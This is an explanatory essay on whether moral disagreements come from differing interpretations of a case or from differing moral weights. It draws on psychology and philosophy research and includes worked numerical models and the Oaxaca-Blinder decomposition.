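# Are moral judgments fully explained by how people interpret a situation?

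## What does it mean for a judgment to be explained by construal?

A moral judgment is a verdict on something a person did, such as that it was wrong or that the person deserves blame for it. When two people reach opposite verdicts on the same act, they may value different things, or they may value the same things but disagree about what happened. Two parents, for example, might argue over whether it is wrong to spank a child. One thinks spanking frightens the child and does lasting damage, while the other thinks it stings for a minute and teaches the child to stay out of the road. If they agreed on what spanking does to children, their moral disagreement might disappear.

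Some psychologists have suggested that moral disagreement in general comes from people interpreting cases differently. In the strongest version of this idea, two people who interpret a case in exactly the same way will always judge it the same way. Whether evidence about the facts could in principle end every moral dispute depends on whether this is true.

### Construal, weight and threshold

A judge, in what follows, is anyone who makes a moral judgment. The judge's *construal* is their descriptive picture of the case: what happened, who caused and intended it, who suffered harm, and how likely each outcome was. A *weight* is how much a given feature of that picture, such as a given amount of perceived harm, moves the judgment. The *threshold* is the point at which the combined considerations turn into a verdict such as "wrong". The simplest model that contains all of these is a sum:

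judgment = threshold term + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Higher scores mean harsher judgments, and any score above zero means the judge calls the act "wrong". The threshold term is a constant specific to each judge. Someone with a term of −3 calls an act wrong only if the weighted features add up to more than 3. Features that count in the act's favour, such as a benefit to the child, are subtracted.

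The *construal thesis* is the claim that once two judges' construals are the same, their moral judgments are the same too. In terms of the model, weights and threshold terms do not vary from judge to judge. (The thesis leaves room for weights to matter a great deal. Everyone might care twice as much about harm as about benefit, and the thesis would hold so long as everyone did.)

In *Mental states*, a review of when an offender's intentions and beliefs affect moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions. They separate how much evidence about the offender's mind people look for, how much weight they give it, and how high a standard they set before condemning. In their account, people tend to be generous in all three respects when judging a member of their own group, so we cannot tell from leniency alone which of the three explains it.

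The construal must be descriptive, or the thesis becomes trivial. If Anna's construal included seeing the act as cruel, it would already contain her verdict. Separating description from verdict is harder than it looks. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, points out that when people judge an accident, they consider whether the agent could have prevented it and whether the agent should have. The first depends on what the agent was able to foresee or do, while the second is a matter of obligation, on which two judges can differ even if they agree on every fact. A questionnaire item about "carelessness" probably measures some of both.

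### Two explanations of one disagreement

Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same spanking and consider only its harm and its benefit, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If both threshold terms are zero, each person's judgment is the weight they give harm times the harm they perceive, minus the weight they give benefit times the benefit they perceive. The numbers are invented, and they produce the same pair of verdicts in two cases.

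| | Harm seen | Benefit seen | Weight on harm | Weight on benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different construals: Anna | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Different construals: Ben | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Different weights: Anna | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Different weights: Ben | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 |

In the upper half of the table, Anna and Ben use the same weights but interpret the spanking differently. Anna's score is 1 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, so she calls the act wrong. Ben's is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so he does not. In the lower half, they interpret the spanking the same way but give its features different weights. Anna still scores 1.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 5, and Ben still scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −1.

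Someone who hears only the verdicts can't tell which half of the table is true. (A difference in thresholds would also produce these verdicts. If Anna and Ben both have the picture 4 and 4 and the weights 1 and 0.5, each starts at 2, and a threshold term of 3 for Anna and −3 for Ben brings them to 5 and −1.) If the upper half is true, a good study of how spanking affects children could change Ben's mind, or Anna's. If the lower half is true, they already agree on everything such a study could show.

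### Which features go into the sum

Real people consider more than harm and benefit when they make moral judgments. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews the leading psychological models and finds that they overlap considerably. People register that something bad happened and that an agent caused it. They consider whether the agent acted intentionally, what the agent wanted and why, what the agent believed, and whether the agent could have foreseen and controlled the outcome. The agent's reasons can reverse the judgment. In an example from Malle, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is doing it to remove sea urchin spines from her foot.

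In *Crime and punishment*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) measured how much some of these features matter, using vignettes, short written cases whose details an experimenter can vary one at a time. In one vignette, Jenny is in a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the hand burns or the partner happens to let go in time. Combining these factors gives eight versions, and Cushman wrote eight such scenarios. He asked each group of 160 people a different question and calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

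| Question about the agent | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

A factor's share of the variation gives a rough idea of its weight here. Each factor had two settings that occurred equally often, so the distance it moved the ratings is proportional to the square root of its share. Jenny's belief therefore moved ratings of wrongness about four and a half times as far as the burn did, but ratings of blame only one and a half times as far.

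The results also show that a plain sum is a decent approximation, though the weight on one feature can depend on which other features are present. Cushman found that the factors' effects on blame mostly added up, whereas they should multiply if blame requires both a harm and an intention, as theories of blame had long held. He then changed the harmless versions so that Jenny's partner lets go but picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in this case than when nobody got hurt, and her beliefs now mattered more when she had caused the burn than when she had not. That interaction explained about 5% of the variation in blame.

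### Wrongness, blame and punishment are different judgments

Two people can also seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. Malle distinguishes evaluations ("that's bad"), norm judgments ("that's forbidden"), judgments of wrongness, and judgments of blame. On his account, judgments of wrongness are typically about intentional acts and depend on the agent's mental states. Blame is directed at a person and can also cover accidents. It depends on the same information as wrongness, plus the outcome, the agent's causal role, and whether the agent could have prevented the harm. He treats punishment separately, as a sanction based on moral judgments.

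The differences appear even between questions that look like opposites. In an experiment that Malle describes, participants considered diverting a runaway train, which would save many people and leave one to die. Some were asked whether diverting it was permissible, and 65% of them said yes. Others were asked whether it was wrong, and 49% of them said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", that second figure should have been about 35%.

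The size of the difference in weights between these judgments is less certain than Cushman's table suggests. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2024), 145 French psychology students rated both wrongness and blame across a much larger set of vignettes than Cushman's. Intent, outcome and causal role all affected the ratings. The researchers had predicted that outcomes would count for more in blame and intent for more in wrongness, but they found no clear difference of either kind. Their students answered both questions, whereas Cushman's participants answered only one, and people who see both may keep their answers consistent. That could explain the discrepancy, but the exact percentages remain unsettled.

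Researchers also disagree about what "wrong" means. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* defends a narrower notion, on which an act is wrong if a norm forbids it, often regardless of what the agent intended. Intent may then matter in other ways to culpability, punishment and the duty to make amends. Malle's evidence from ordinary English points the other way, since only one of 100 randomly sampled uses of "morally wrong" concerned arguably unintentional behaviour. Perhaps the two are describing different judgments, because judging only that an act breaches a norm is close to what Malle calls a norm judgment. Either way, a study that asks one person about wrongness and another about blame cannot test whether the same construal leads to the same judgment.

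### How much construal is supposed to explain

People who say that construal explains moral judgment can mean claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that construal *influences* judgment. Hardly anyone denies this. Change what Jenny believes and people's ratings change.

A stronger claim is that construal *predicts most of the variation* in judgments. Whether this is true depends on the case. *Morality on the road* reports an experiment with traffic vignettes that varied the agent, the deed and the consequence. In a story set at an intersection, a model using these three factors and one other explained about 49% of the variation in moral judgment. In a story about a dog, the same kind of model explained about 8%, which was not distinguishable from chance. These figures, like Cushman's, concern what the text stated, whereas the construal thesis is about the reader's own picture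 of the case, which may differ from the text.

The strongest claim, which is the construal thesis itself, is that construal *predicts all of the variation* in moral judgments. Taken literally, this is false. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that people change some of their own ratings when they see the same dilemmas again, even though the overall pattern of their judgments stays quite stable. Some of that change is presumably noise, which no theory should have to predict. A fair test is therefore whether there is anything systematic in the *residual*, the difference in judgment that remains after accounting for differences in measured construal.

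Distraction may produce a residual of this sort. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged harmful acts while a second task distracted them. They could still tell accidents from intentional harms, but they judged the accidents more harshly than undistracted people did. The reviewers take this to mean that distracted people give innocent intentions less weight. That reading is reasonable, but a defender of the construal thesis could ask whether the distracted participants also saw more carelessness in the accidents. If they did, part of the residual would be a difference in construal that the experimenters had not measured.

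Saying that construal explains a judgment also implies that the construal produces the judgment. The models that Guglielmo groups together as biased information models reverse this order. In these models, people first feel that an agent or outcome is bad, and the feeling then shapes what they believe about causes and intentions. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, which Kupfer and colleagues recount, a speeding driver causes an accident. People attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness, to him when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Malle considers the evidence for these models mostly indirect, because people can draw ordinary inferences about a man from learning that he keeps cocaine at home. But if verdicts did shape construals thoroughly enough, people with the same construal would always have the same verdict, and the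 construal would not explain it.

### One judge with two cases, two judges with one case

Much of the evidence concerns why a single person judges two cases differently. For example, people generally consider killing worse than letting die, and Cushman and Young (2011) found that this is mainly because people see the killer as more of a cause of the death. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) compared how the same children describe and judge conflicts in which they got hurt and conflicts in which they hurt somebody else.

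The construal thesis is about why two people judge the same case differently. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* gives the example of John Harvey Kellogg, the doctor known for breakfast cereal, who condemned masturbation on the ground that it did more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. A modern reader who thinks the practice is harmless disagrees with Kellogg about the facts as well as about whether it is wrong.

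Answering one kind of question does not answer the other. Suppose everyone judges killing worse than letting die because they see the killer as more of a cause. Anna could still judge both more harshly than Ben does, for reasons that have nothing to do with causes. Cushman's percentages leave this possibility open because he calculated them after averaging over participants, which removed any differences between individuals.

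Those differences can be large. *Does it matter who harmed whom?* reports how wrong people in six countries considered physical harm committed by and against insiders and outsiders. A statistical model that used who harmed whom, a measure of distance and the judge's country explained about 13% of the variation in their ratings. Adding a constant for each judge, to allow for people who rate everything higher or lower than others do, raised this to about 41%. This constant looks like the threshold term in the sum at the start of this section, but it could equally come from some judges seeing more harm in every story.

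## Do people who disagree morally judge the same act?

In 1939 the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people who disagree morally are usually not judging the same act. He was replying to ethical relativists, who concluded from the variety of moral codes around the world that nothing in human morality is constant. Duncker accepted the variety, but according to Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003), he thought the relativists had overlooked that their conclusion requires cases in which two groups understand an act in the same way and still value it in opposite ways. If the groups understand the act differently, they are evaluating two different things and might agree on every moral principle.

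Duncker used the "meaning" of an act to refer to the features of the situation that a person is responding to, roughly the person's construal of it. He reviewed the relativists' evidence and concluded that meaning and value have an "invariant relation", so when people value an act differently, the act also has a different meaning for them. This is an early form of the construal thesis, although Duncker's "meaning" may cover more than description.

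### Lending at interest

Duncker's example was lending money at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is routine today. On his account, people in early societies mostly borrowed out of desperate need, while people in a capitalist economy borrow to produce something and sell it at a profit.

A farmer borrows ten sacks of grain after a bad harvest and has to return twelve. The family eats the grain, so the extra two sacks come out of next year's food. A merchant borrows 10,000 coins, buys a cargo, makes a profit of 3,000 and gives the lender 1,000 of it. Both loans are "lending at interest", but someone who condemns the first and accepts the second may be applying one principle to both, such as that it's wrong to profit from another person's hunger. So verdicts on lending could have reversed over the centuries without any change in what people valued.

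The usury example shows only that people could have come to accept lending at interest without changing their values. Their values may have changed over the same centuries, and the historical record doesn't separate that change from the change in how they understood loans. Duncker's reading implies that an ancient opponent of usury would have accepted the merchant's loan if he had understood it, but nobody can test this.

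Cases in which both the meanings and the verdicts differ are compatible with the construal thesis, but they are just as compatible with the thesis being false. Collecting more of them weakens the relativist's evidence without giving Duncker much support. A case in which the meanings match would distinguish the two views.

### Asch's charge against both sides

The social psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. He thought that moral absolutists and relativists both mistakenly assumed that an act has the same meaning in every setting. They made this assumption about lending at interest, for example, whether they said that it is always wrong or that it is wrong in one society and right in another. Asch traced the mistake to elementarism, the assumption that mental life consists of separate units that do not affect each other. He proposed instead *relational determination*, the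 view that context determines what an act means and that this meaning determines its value.

I think this charge fits crude versions of the two views better than careful ones.

A relativist can accept that the meaning of an act varies between groups, since a single practice that two groups understand identically but judge oppositely would be enough to support relativism. An absolutist can hold an unconditional principle about a situation described in detail, such as the farmer's loan. Duncker's own view looks a lot like this, because if the same meaning always receives the same value, all of humanity shares a single rule for judging any fully described situation.

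Ragsdale has some evidence that meanings vary more than researchers assume. In the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank terms such as "equality" by how much they matter to them, and its designer assumed that the terms mean the same to everyone. When Ragsdale asked people to interpret the values they had ranked, their interpretations tended to change with the ranking, so someone who ranked equality first understood it very differently from someone who ranked it last. This fits Duncker's view, but how much people value equality could instead shape how they interpret it, since someone who doesn't care for equality has a reason to describe it unflatteringly.

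### Brandt among the Hopi

One way to test the argument is to find a practice that two groups judge differently, list the factual beliefs that might account for the difference, and check whether the groups differ in any of them. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried this in the 1950s. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) explains that he found existing ethnographies of little use because they rarely showed how much of a moral disagreement came from religious or cosmological beliefs. So he went to study the Hopi of the American Southwest himself.

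Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as "pets". They played roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated what many white Americans would find disturbing. Duncker could have explained the difference if the Hopi had thought that animals feel no pain or that the afterlife makes up for their suffering, but Brandt's informants believed neither. They seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did, which should have made them stricter. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

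Brandt held that groups sometimes judge differently even when their beliefs are identical, though he warned that the uncertainties of ethnography make it hard to be confident about this. His caution seems right, because researchers can only rule out the beliefs they think to ask about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) also refers readers to a critique by the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who emphasises that cultures are not unified or clearly bounded. An informant's remark that nobody objects is therefore weak evidence of what Hopi adults in general thought.

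A follower of Duncker could also reply that people with the same beliefs may still construe the act differently. For Duncker, meaning consists of the features a person is responding to, and a Hopi adult could believe that birds feel pain without having the pain in mind while watching children play. To test this reply, someone would have to draw people's attention to the bird's pain and ask them again. Without such a test, a follower could defend the thesis this way against any counterexample.

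### What makes a disagreement fundamental

Philosophers call a moral disagreement *fundamental* if it does not come from a disagreement about the facts. Ragsdale explains that Brandt and William Frankena used this idea to separate three claims that people tend to confuse under the name of relativism. Descriptive relativism is the claim that some disagreements between groups are fundamental. Metaethical relativism is the further claim that there is no valid way to determine which side is correct, and normative relativism is the claim that people should follow their own group's values or tolerate those of others. Only descriptive relativism conflicts with the construal thesis.

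Later writers often use a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. In Brandt's version of those circumstances, people are impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the facts, and free from abnormal states of mind such as exhaustion or depression.

A disagreement can refute the construal thesis without being radical. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree about everything a rent cap would do, but disagree about its fairness solely out of self-interest. They would agree if they were impartial, so their disagreement isn't radical. But they construe the cap the same way and reach opposite verdicts, which the thesis rules out.

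Most of the philosophical debate concerns the stricter standard because of what it implies for moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. The realist Richard Boyd claimed that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Doris and Stich doubt this, citing mainly research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" in the American South, where people see an insult as a challenge that a man has to answer, with violence if necessary.

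In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers across the United States a letter from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old man. In one version, the applicant admitted to a manslaughter conviction for killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from southern employers were more cooperative and sympathetic to the killer than those from northern employers, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike.

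If southern employers were simply more forgiving in general, they should have been kinder to the thief as well. But the experiment doesn't show how the employers pictured the killing. One southern employer wrote back that it was "just an unfortunate incident" and that anyone could have ended up in the applicant's position. This employer seems to be describing the event at least partly differently, with more provocation and less reason to expect further violence. Doris and Stich find it hard to imagine which factual agreement would make northerners and southerners converge. Agreement about how the applicant would behave in future seems like one candidate.

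Nisbett and Cohen also ran a laboratory experiment with white male students at the University of Michigan. A man working for the experimenters bumped into each student in a corridor and swore at him. Testosterone and cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose much more in southerners than in northerners. This is good evidence that southerners reacted more strongly, but it doesn't show whether they saw a graver insult or cared more about the same one.

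Doris and Stich anticipate a version of this worry. "Insult" is what philosophers call a *thick* term, one that mixes description with evaluation, so it's difficult to say how much of the regional disagreement is factual. They answer that this doesn't help the realist, who must separate the two to show that the disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts. That is fair, but anyone who wants to show that it comes from different values must separate them too. Doris and Stich call their conclusions tentative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another possibility, that the disagreement might not survive if both sides reflected more systematically on their moral beliefs.

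### When the facts are an afterthought

The philosopher Nicholas Smyth thinks that appeals to factual disagreement fail for a different reason. He argues that people often reach the verdict first and find the facts later. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) gives the example of someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. The belief about disease logically supports the verdict, but the verdict probably comes from disgust, and the speaker would keep the verdict even if the belief turned out to be false.

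Smyth makes the same argument about capital punishment. Supporters and opponents often disagree about whether it deters crime, but he expects that few people on either side would switch if they learned they were wrong about deterrence, because retributive feelings drive much of the support and compassion drives much of the opposition. He allows that an extreme belief, such as that one execution would prevent all future violent crime, might change people's minds. Developmental psychologists call a factual belief that bears on a moral judgment an *informational assumption*, and experiments can test whether people's judgments change when such a belief does.

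Smyth also supposes that gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual belief the other 25%. If the two parties to a disagreement are independent of each other, the chance that both beliefs rest on the facts is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. He takes this to be the share of disagreements that factual ignorance can definitely explain. In another 37.5% of cases, only one party's belief rests on the facts, and he accepts that factual ignorance can explain some of these. So even on his own assumptions, the share could be anywhere from 6% to about 44%. The 75% is also an illustrative assumption, based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments.

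If Smyth is right, the construal thesis faces two problems. People who keep their verdict after changing their mind about the facts will disagree with others who share their construal, which would make the thesis false. And people who adopt whatever facts suit their verdict will make the thesis look true, as in the biased information models. Smyth doesn't claim to have shown that factual explanations always fail, and he describes his evidence as less than decisive.

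### A thesis that could not fail

Duncker's thesis is worth testing only if "meaning", like a construal, excludes verdicts such as "this is cruel". If it included them, any moral disagreement would count as a difference in meaning, and Brandt could not have found a counterexample, whatever the Hopi had told him about the birds. Counterexamples are possible when meaning covers only descriptive features, and Brandt may have found one.

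Duncker wrote that interest no longer means "an exploitation of necessities", but calling a loan exploitation is already a criticism of it. His example works without the word, though. Borrowers used to be in need and earned nothing with the money, whereas now they usually expect a profit. Someone who condemns interest and someone who defends it could both accept that description.

Abortion, to which Ragsdale applies Duncker's analysis, is a weaker example. Opponents generally hold that the fetus is a fully human being, and supporters generally deny it, but this disagreement may not be purely factual. Smyth points out that "person", a term similar to "fully human being", is covertly moral, because people tend to apply it according to moral views they already hold. Two people could agree on when a fetus can feel pain and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about whether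 it is a person in the sense that matters to them.

Smyth finds the same thing in the history of bigotry. In the twelfth century the abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Yet he was addressing Jews directly and expected them to understand him, so he can't have thought that they lacked human intelligence. He objected that they denied the divinity of Christ, which they did. Better information about Jews' capacities could not have changed his mind, so his case doesn't fit what philosophers sometimes suggest, that bigots shared our belief in human equality and were merely misinformed about who was human.

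One test of whether a proposed construal already contains a moral verdict is whether someone who disagrees could accept it and keep their own verdict. "He said it to humiliate him in front of his friends" passes, since someone can agree and still think that violence was the wrong response, but "He gave him good reason to fight" fails. Some thick terms may not separate into a description and a verdict, and in those cases it isn't clear what the construal thesis predicts.

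### When "construal" means a choice of standard

Psychologists also use the word "construal" for the standard a person applies to an act, as distinct from a description of the act or a verdict on it. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) use it this way in *The Importance of Moral Construal*. They showed students a series of actions, such as recycling or shoplifting, and asked for either a moral rating of whether the action would be right or wrong, or a pragmatic rating of whether it would be good or bad for the student personally. After each rating, the students said how far other people should do the same thing.

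In the first two experiments, no student rated the same action both morally and non-morally. In the third, every student did, switching between the two standards from one trial to the next. For half of these students, the non-moral rating was of how pleasant the action would be. Students gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Each cell below gives the moral figure first and the non-moral figure second.

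| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 44 | 66 | 145 |
| Average rating | 4.07 / 4.04 | 4.21 / 4.27 | 4.19 / 4.17 |
| Extremity (squared distance from the mean) | 5.85 / 5.59 | 5.53 / 5.32 | 5.10 / 4.64 |
| Seconds taken to rate | 3.60 / 3.88 | 3.19 / 3.39 | 3.66 / 3.82 |
| Strength of link to what others should do | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.58 |

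Moral ratings were faster and more extreme, and they predicted more closely what the students thought everyone should do. On average, they were no harsher or kinder. The difference in extremity was small and fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment. On the original scale, recovered by taking square roots, moral ratings were about 0.05 points further from the mean in the first two experiments and 0.1 points in the third.

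Van Bavel and colleagues conclude that construal shapes evaluation, which is true in their sense of "construal." But they varied whether students judged an action morally or pragmatically, while the construal thesis is about people who answer the same question. The moral question may also have brought different facts to mind. The researchers suggest that a person might think of the environment when judging recycling morally, and of the time and effort when judging it pragmatically. They did not measure what the students had in mind, so the experiments can't distinguish a change in how students interpreted an action from a change in the standard they applied.

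The same ambiguity can arise between two people. Anna and Ben might agree that recycling takes ten minutes a week and saves a certain amount of energy, but Anna thinks it is a duty and Ben thinks it is optional. They agree on every descriptive feature of recycling and disagree about how much the energy saved matters morally compared with the ten minutes. A researcher who recorded "sees recycling as a moral issue" as part of Anna's construal would nevertheless conclude that she and Ben interpret recycling differently.

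## When can data separate interpretation from weight?

A researcher can avoid the mistake about recycling by recording only descriptive features of what Anna and Ben see. But even with all their ratings, the researcher often can't tell how much of a judgment comes from what the judge sees and how much from the weight the judge gives it. Statisticians call a quantity in a model *identifiable* if the available data can narrow it to one value. In the simple sum of weighted features and a threshold term, neither the weights nor the perceived features are identifiable from ratings alone.

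### Why ratings fix only a product

Suppose Anna reads two versions of a story in which a father hits his son, with an open hand in one and a belt in the other. The versions differ only in how much the boy suffers, and she rates the belt version 6 points worse. In the additive model, those 6 points are her weight on harm multiplied by the difference in harm she perceives. She might see 6 more points of harm and give harm a weight of 1, or see 3 more points and give it a weight of 2. We can't tell which from her ratings, because doubling her weight and halving every amount of harm she perceives would leave them all the same. Showing her more stories doesn't help, because each new story adds another perceived harm that we don't know.

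The threshold term causes a similar problem. If Anna saw 2 more points of harm in every story, we could lower her threshold term by twice her weight and again get the same ratings.

The effect of a detail on ratings is the difference readers perceive multiplied by the weight they give it, so the percentages in Cushman's welding experiment don't measure weight alone. Jenny's belief affected ratings of wrongness much more than the burn did, but this may be partly because readers saw a bigger difference between knowing and not knowing that the metal would heat up than between a burned and an unburned hand. Comparing wrongness with blame is safer because the participants who rated wrongness read the same stories as those who rated blame. If both groups pictured the stories alike, the perceived differences cancel out, and belief had about three times as much weight relative to the burn in ratings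 of wrongness as in ratings of blame.

### Anderson's averaging model

The psychologist Norman Anderson found a way around the product problem for judgments that follow an average instead of a sum. In his *information integration theory*, each piece of information has a value and a weight, and people combine them by a simple algebraic rule. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, set out the version in which the rule is a weighted average:

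rating = (w0 × v0 + w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + …) / (w0 + w1 + w2 + …)

Here v1 is the value of the first piece of information on the rating scale, and w1 is its weight. v0 and w0 are the value and weight of the initial impression, which is the opinion a person has before learning anything about the case.

The simplest case leaves out the initial impression. Suppose Anna learns only that a father hurt his son badly, and rates the act 8 out of 10 for wrongness. With one piece of information the weight cancels, so 8 is the value of the harm. Next she learns only that a father was trying to teach his son to stay out of the road, and gives a 2. When she learns both facts about one father, she gives a 6. The average of 8 and 2 is 6 only if the harm has twice the weight of the intention. If Ben also gives a 6 when he knows both facts, but rates them 10 and 2 separately, he weights them equally.

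Weight and value trade off again if Anna starts with an initial impression. If that impression has a value of 0 and a weight of 1, and she rates the harm alone at 4, the harm could have a value of 8 and a weight of 1, or a value of 6 and a weight of 2.

But in an average, each new piece of information reduces the influence of the others by an amount that depends only on the weights. In this invented example, an experimenter varies the harm (mild or serious) and the intention (good or bad), and describes each both alone and with the other.

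| Change in the story | Effect on the rating when described alone | Effect when both are described |
|---|---|---|
| Harm goes from mild to serious | 4 | 3 |
| Intention goes from good to bad | 2 | 1 |

Learning about the intention reduces the effect of harm by a quarter, so the intention has a quarter of the total weight. Learning about the harm reduces the effect of intention by half, so the harm has half of the total weight, which leaves a quarter for the initial impression. We can now also calculate the difference in value between mild and serious harm. The effect of harm in the right-hand column is this difference times harm's share of the weight, so the difference is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points. If Anna were adding instead of averaging, each effect would be the same in both columns and we couldn't calculate the weights or the difference in value.

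This calculation assumes that mild and serious harm have the same weight. In the more general model, each level of each feature can have its own weight, which adds unknowns. Noventa and colleagues count 10 unknowns for an experiment with two levels of harm and two of intention: four values, four weights and the two terms for the initial impression. That experiment gives only 4 average ratings. With three levels of each feature, there are 14 unknowns and 9 ratings. If participants also rate each level on its own, that adds 6 ratings, for a total of 15, which is enough to solve for the unknowns on this count. Real ratings contain noise, so researchers normally look for the values and weights that best fit all the ratings.

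The method needs some strong assumptions. Harm must have the same value and weight whether or not the story mentions an intention. But someone who reads only that a father badly hurt his son will probably imagine why he did it, and the imagined reason will affect the rating. The initial impression must also stay constant, and Noventa and colleagues doubt that it always does. In their example, people rate how attractive fictional characters are from descriptions of their beauty and personality. A participant's sexual orientation should affect all these ratings in much the same way, whereas a bias picked up from earlier descriptions could affect some more than others. A researcher can allow different initial impressions in different parts of the experiment, but each one adds unknowns.

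Even if all the assumptions hold, a "value" in Anderson's model is not a construal. The value of beauty in the attractiveness experiment is how attractive it makes someone, not how beautiful they are. Likewise, Anna's 8 for serious harm combines how much she thinks the boy suffered with how wrong she thinks it is to make a child suffer that much. She and Ben could picture the same bruises and still give them values of 8 and 5. A researcher has to measure or control what each of them pictures to find out whether it is the same.

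### Four ways to study a disagreement

Anna scores the spanking 5 and Ben scores it −1. They could construe it differently but share the same weights (1 on harm and 0.5 on benefit), or they could weight harm and benefit differently (1.5 and 0.25 for Anna, 0.5 and 0.75 for Ben). The table gives the results that four research designs should produce in each case, with Anna's figures first.

| What the researcher does | If only construals differ | If only weights differ |
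|---|---|---|
| Asks how much harm and benefit each sees | Harm 6 and 2, benefit 2 and 6 | Harm 4 and 4, benefit 4 and 4 |
| Convinces each that the harm is 2 points greater than they thought | Scores 7 and 1 | Scores 8 and 0 |
| Tells both to assume a harm of 4 and a benefit of 4 | Scores 2 and 2 | Scores 5 and −1 |
| Has each judge the case as the other sees it | Scores −1 and 5 | Scores 5 and −1 |

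The easiest design is to ask people what they see, then run a regression to find the weights and the constant that best predict their judgments from their reported construals. This gets around the product problem because the researcher has now measured the perceived harm, as long as a "6" means the same amount of harm to everyone. If each person judges only one case, though, the regression gives only an average weight for the group. To estimate Anna's own weights, the researcher needs her judgments of many cases. The researcher also can't tell from a regression whether the construal came first. Anna may report a lot of harm because she has already condemned the father, as the biased information models predict.

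Changing a belief does establish the direction of influence. If an experimenter randomly chooses who reads evidence that spanking does lasting damage, and those people then judge spanking more harshly than the others do, the evidence made them harsher. The size of the change also shows how much weight each person gives to harm. In the right-hand column, the same 2 extra points of harm move Anna by 3 and Ben by only 1. If they differed only in their thresholds, they would move equally far. But the evidence could also change other beliefs, such as how reckless a parent must be to spank a child. And showing that a belief *can* change people's judgments doesn't show that it explains why they disagreed before. Anna and Ben might both respond to new evidence about harm even if they had always agreed on how harmful spanking is.

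Researchers can test the construal thesis more directly with a *stipulation*, a fact they tell participants to take as given. If Anna and Ben accept the same facts and reliably give different verdicts, then their weights or thresholds differ and the thesis is false. To tell which of the two differs, the researcher has to vary the stipulated facts and compare how much each person's verdict changes. Stipulations cover only the facts that someone thought to include, which is the problem Brandt had with the Hopi. Participants also may not believe the stipulated facts.

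The last design partly solves the problem of missing facts, because Anna describes the case herself and Ben judges it on her description. She can include details a questionnaire would never ask about, such as whether the father looked calm. If Ben agrees with her, her picture of the case was enough to lead someone else to her verdict. If he still disagrees, she may have left out something that seemed too obvious to mention, so the researcher should ask him what he pictured. Her description must also leave out verdicts such as "cruel", or Ben may adopt her moral judgment along with her interpretation.

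### Dividing a gap between two groups

Social scientists have a standard method for explaining a difference between groups, such as two political parties or two countries, called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Baum and Zhou (2023), in *Explaining Disparities at Quantiles*, trace it to papers by Evelyn Kitagawa in 1955 and by Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder in 1973. An economist might use it to work out how much of a pay gap is due to one group having more years of experience, and how much is due to employers paying that group more for each year. For moral judgments, perceived harm takes the place of experience, and the weight on harm takes the place of pay per year.

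Suppose members of group A see 6 points of harm in an act on average and give harm a weight of 0.9, while members of group B see 4 points and give it a weight of 0.6. If the threshold term is zero in both groups, A's average judgment is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and B's is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The gap of 3.0 has three parts:

- Construal: (6 − 4) × 0.6 = 1.2. This is how much B's judgment would rise if its members saw as much harm as A's members do but kept their own weight.
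- Weight: (0.9 − 0.6) × 4 = 1.2. This is how much B's judgment would rise if its members adopted A's weight but went on seeing the same harm.
- Interaction: (6 − 4) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6. This part exists only because the groups differ in both ways, so that A's members apply a larger weight to a larger harm.

If the construal thesis is true and the researcher has measured everything relevant, the weight and interaction parts should both be zero.

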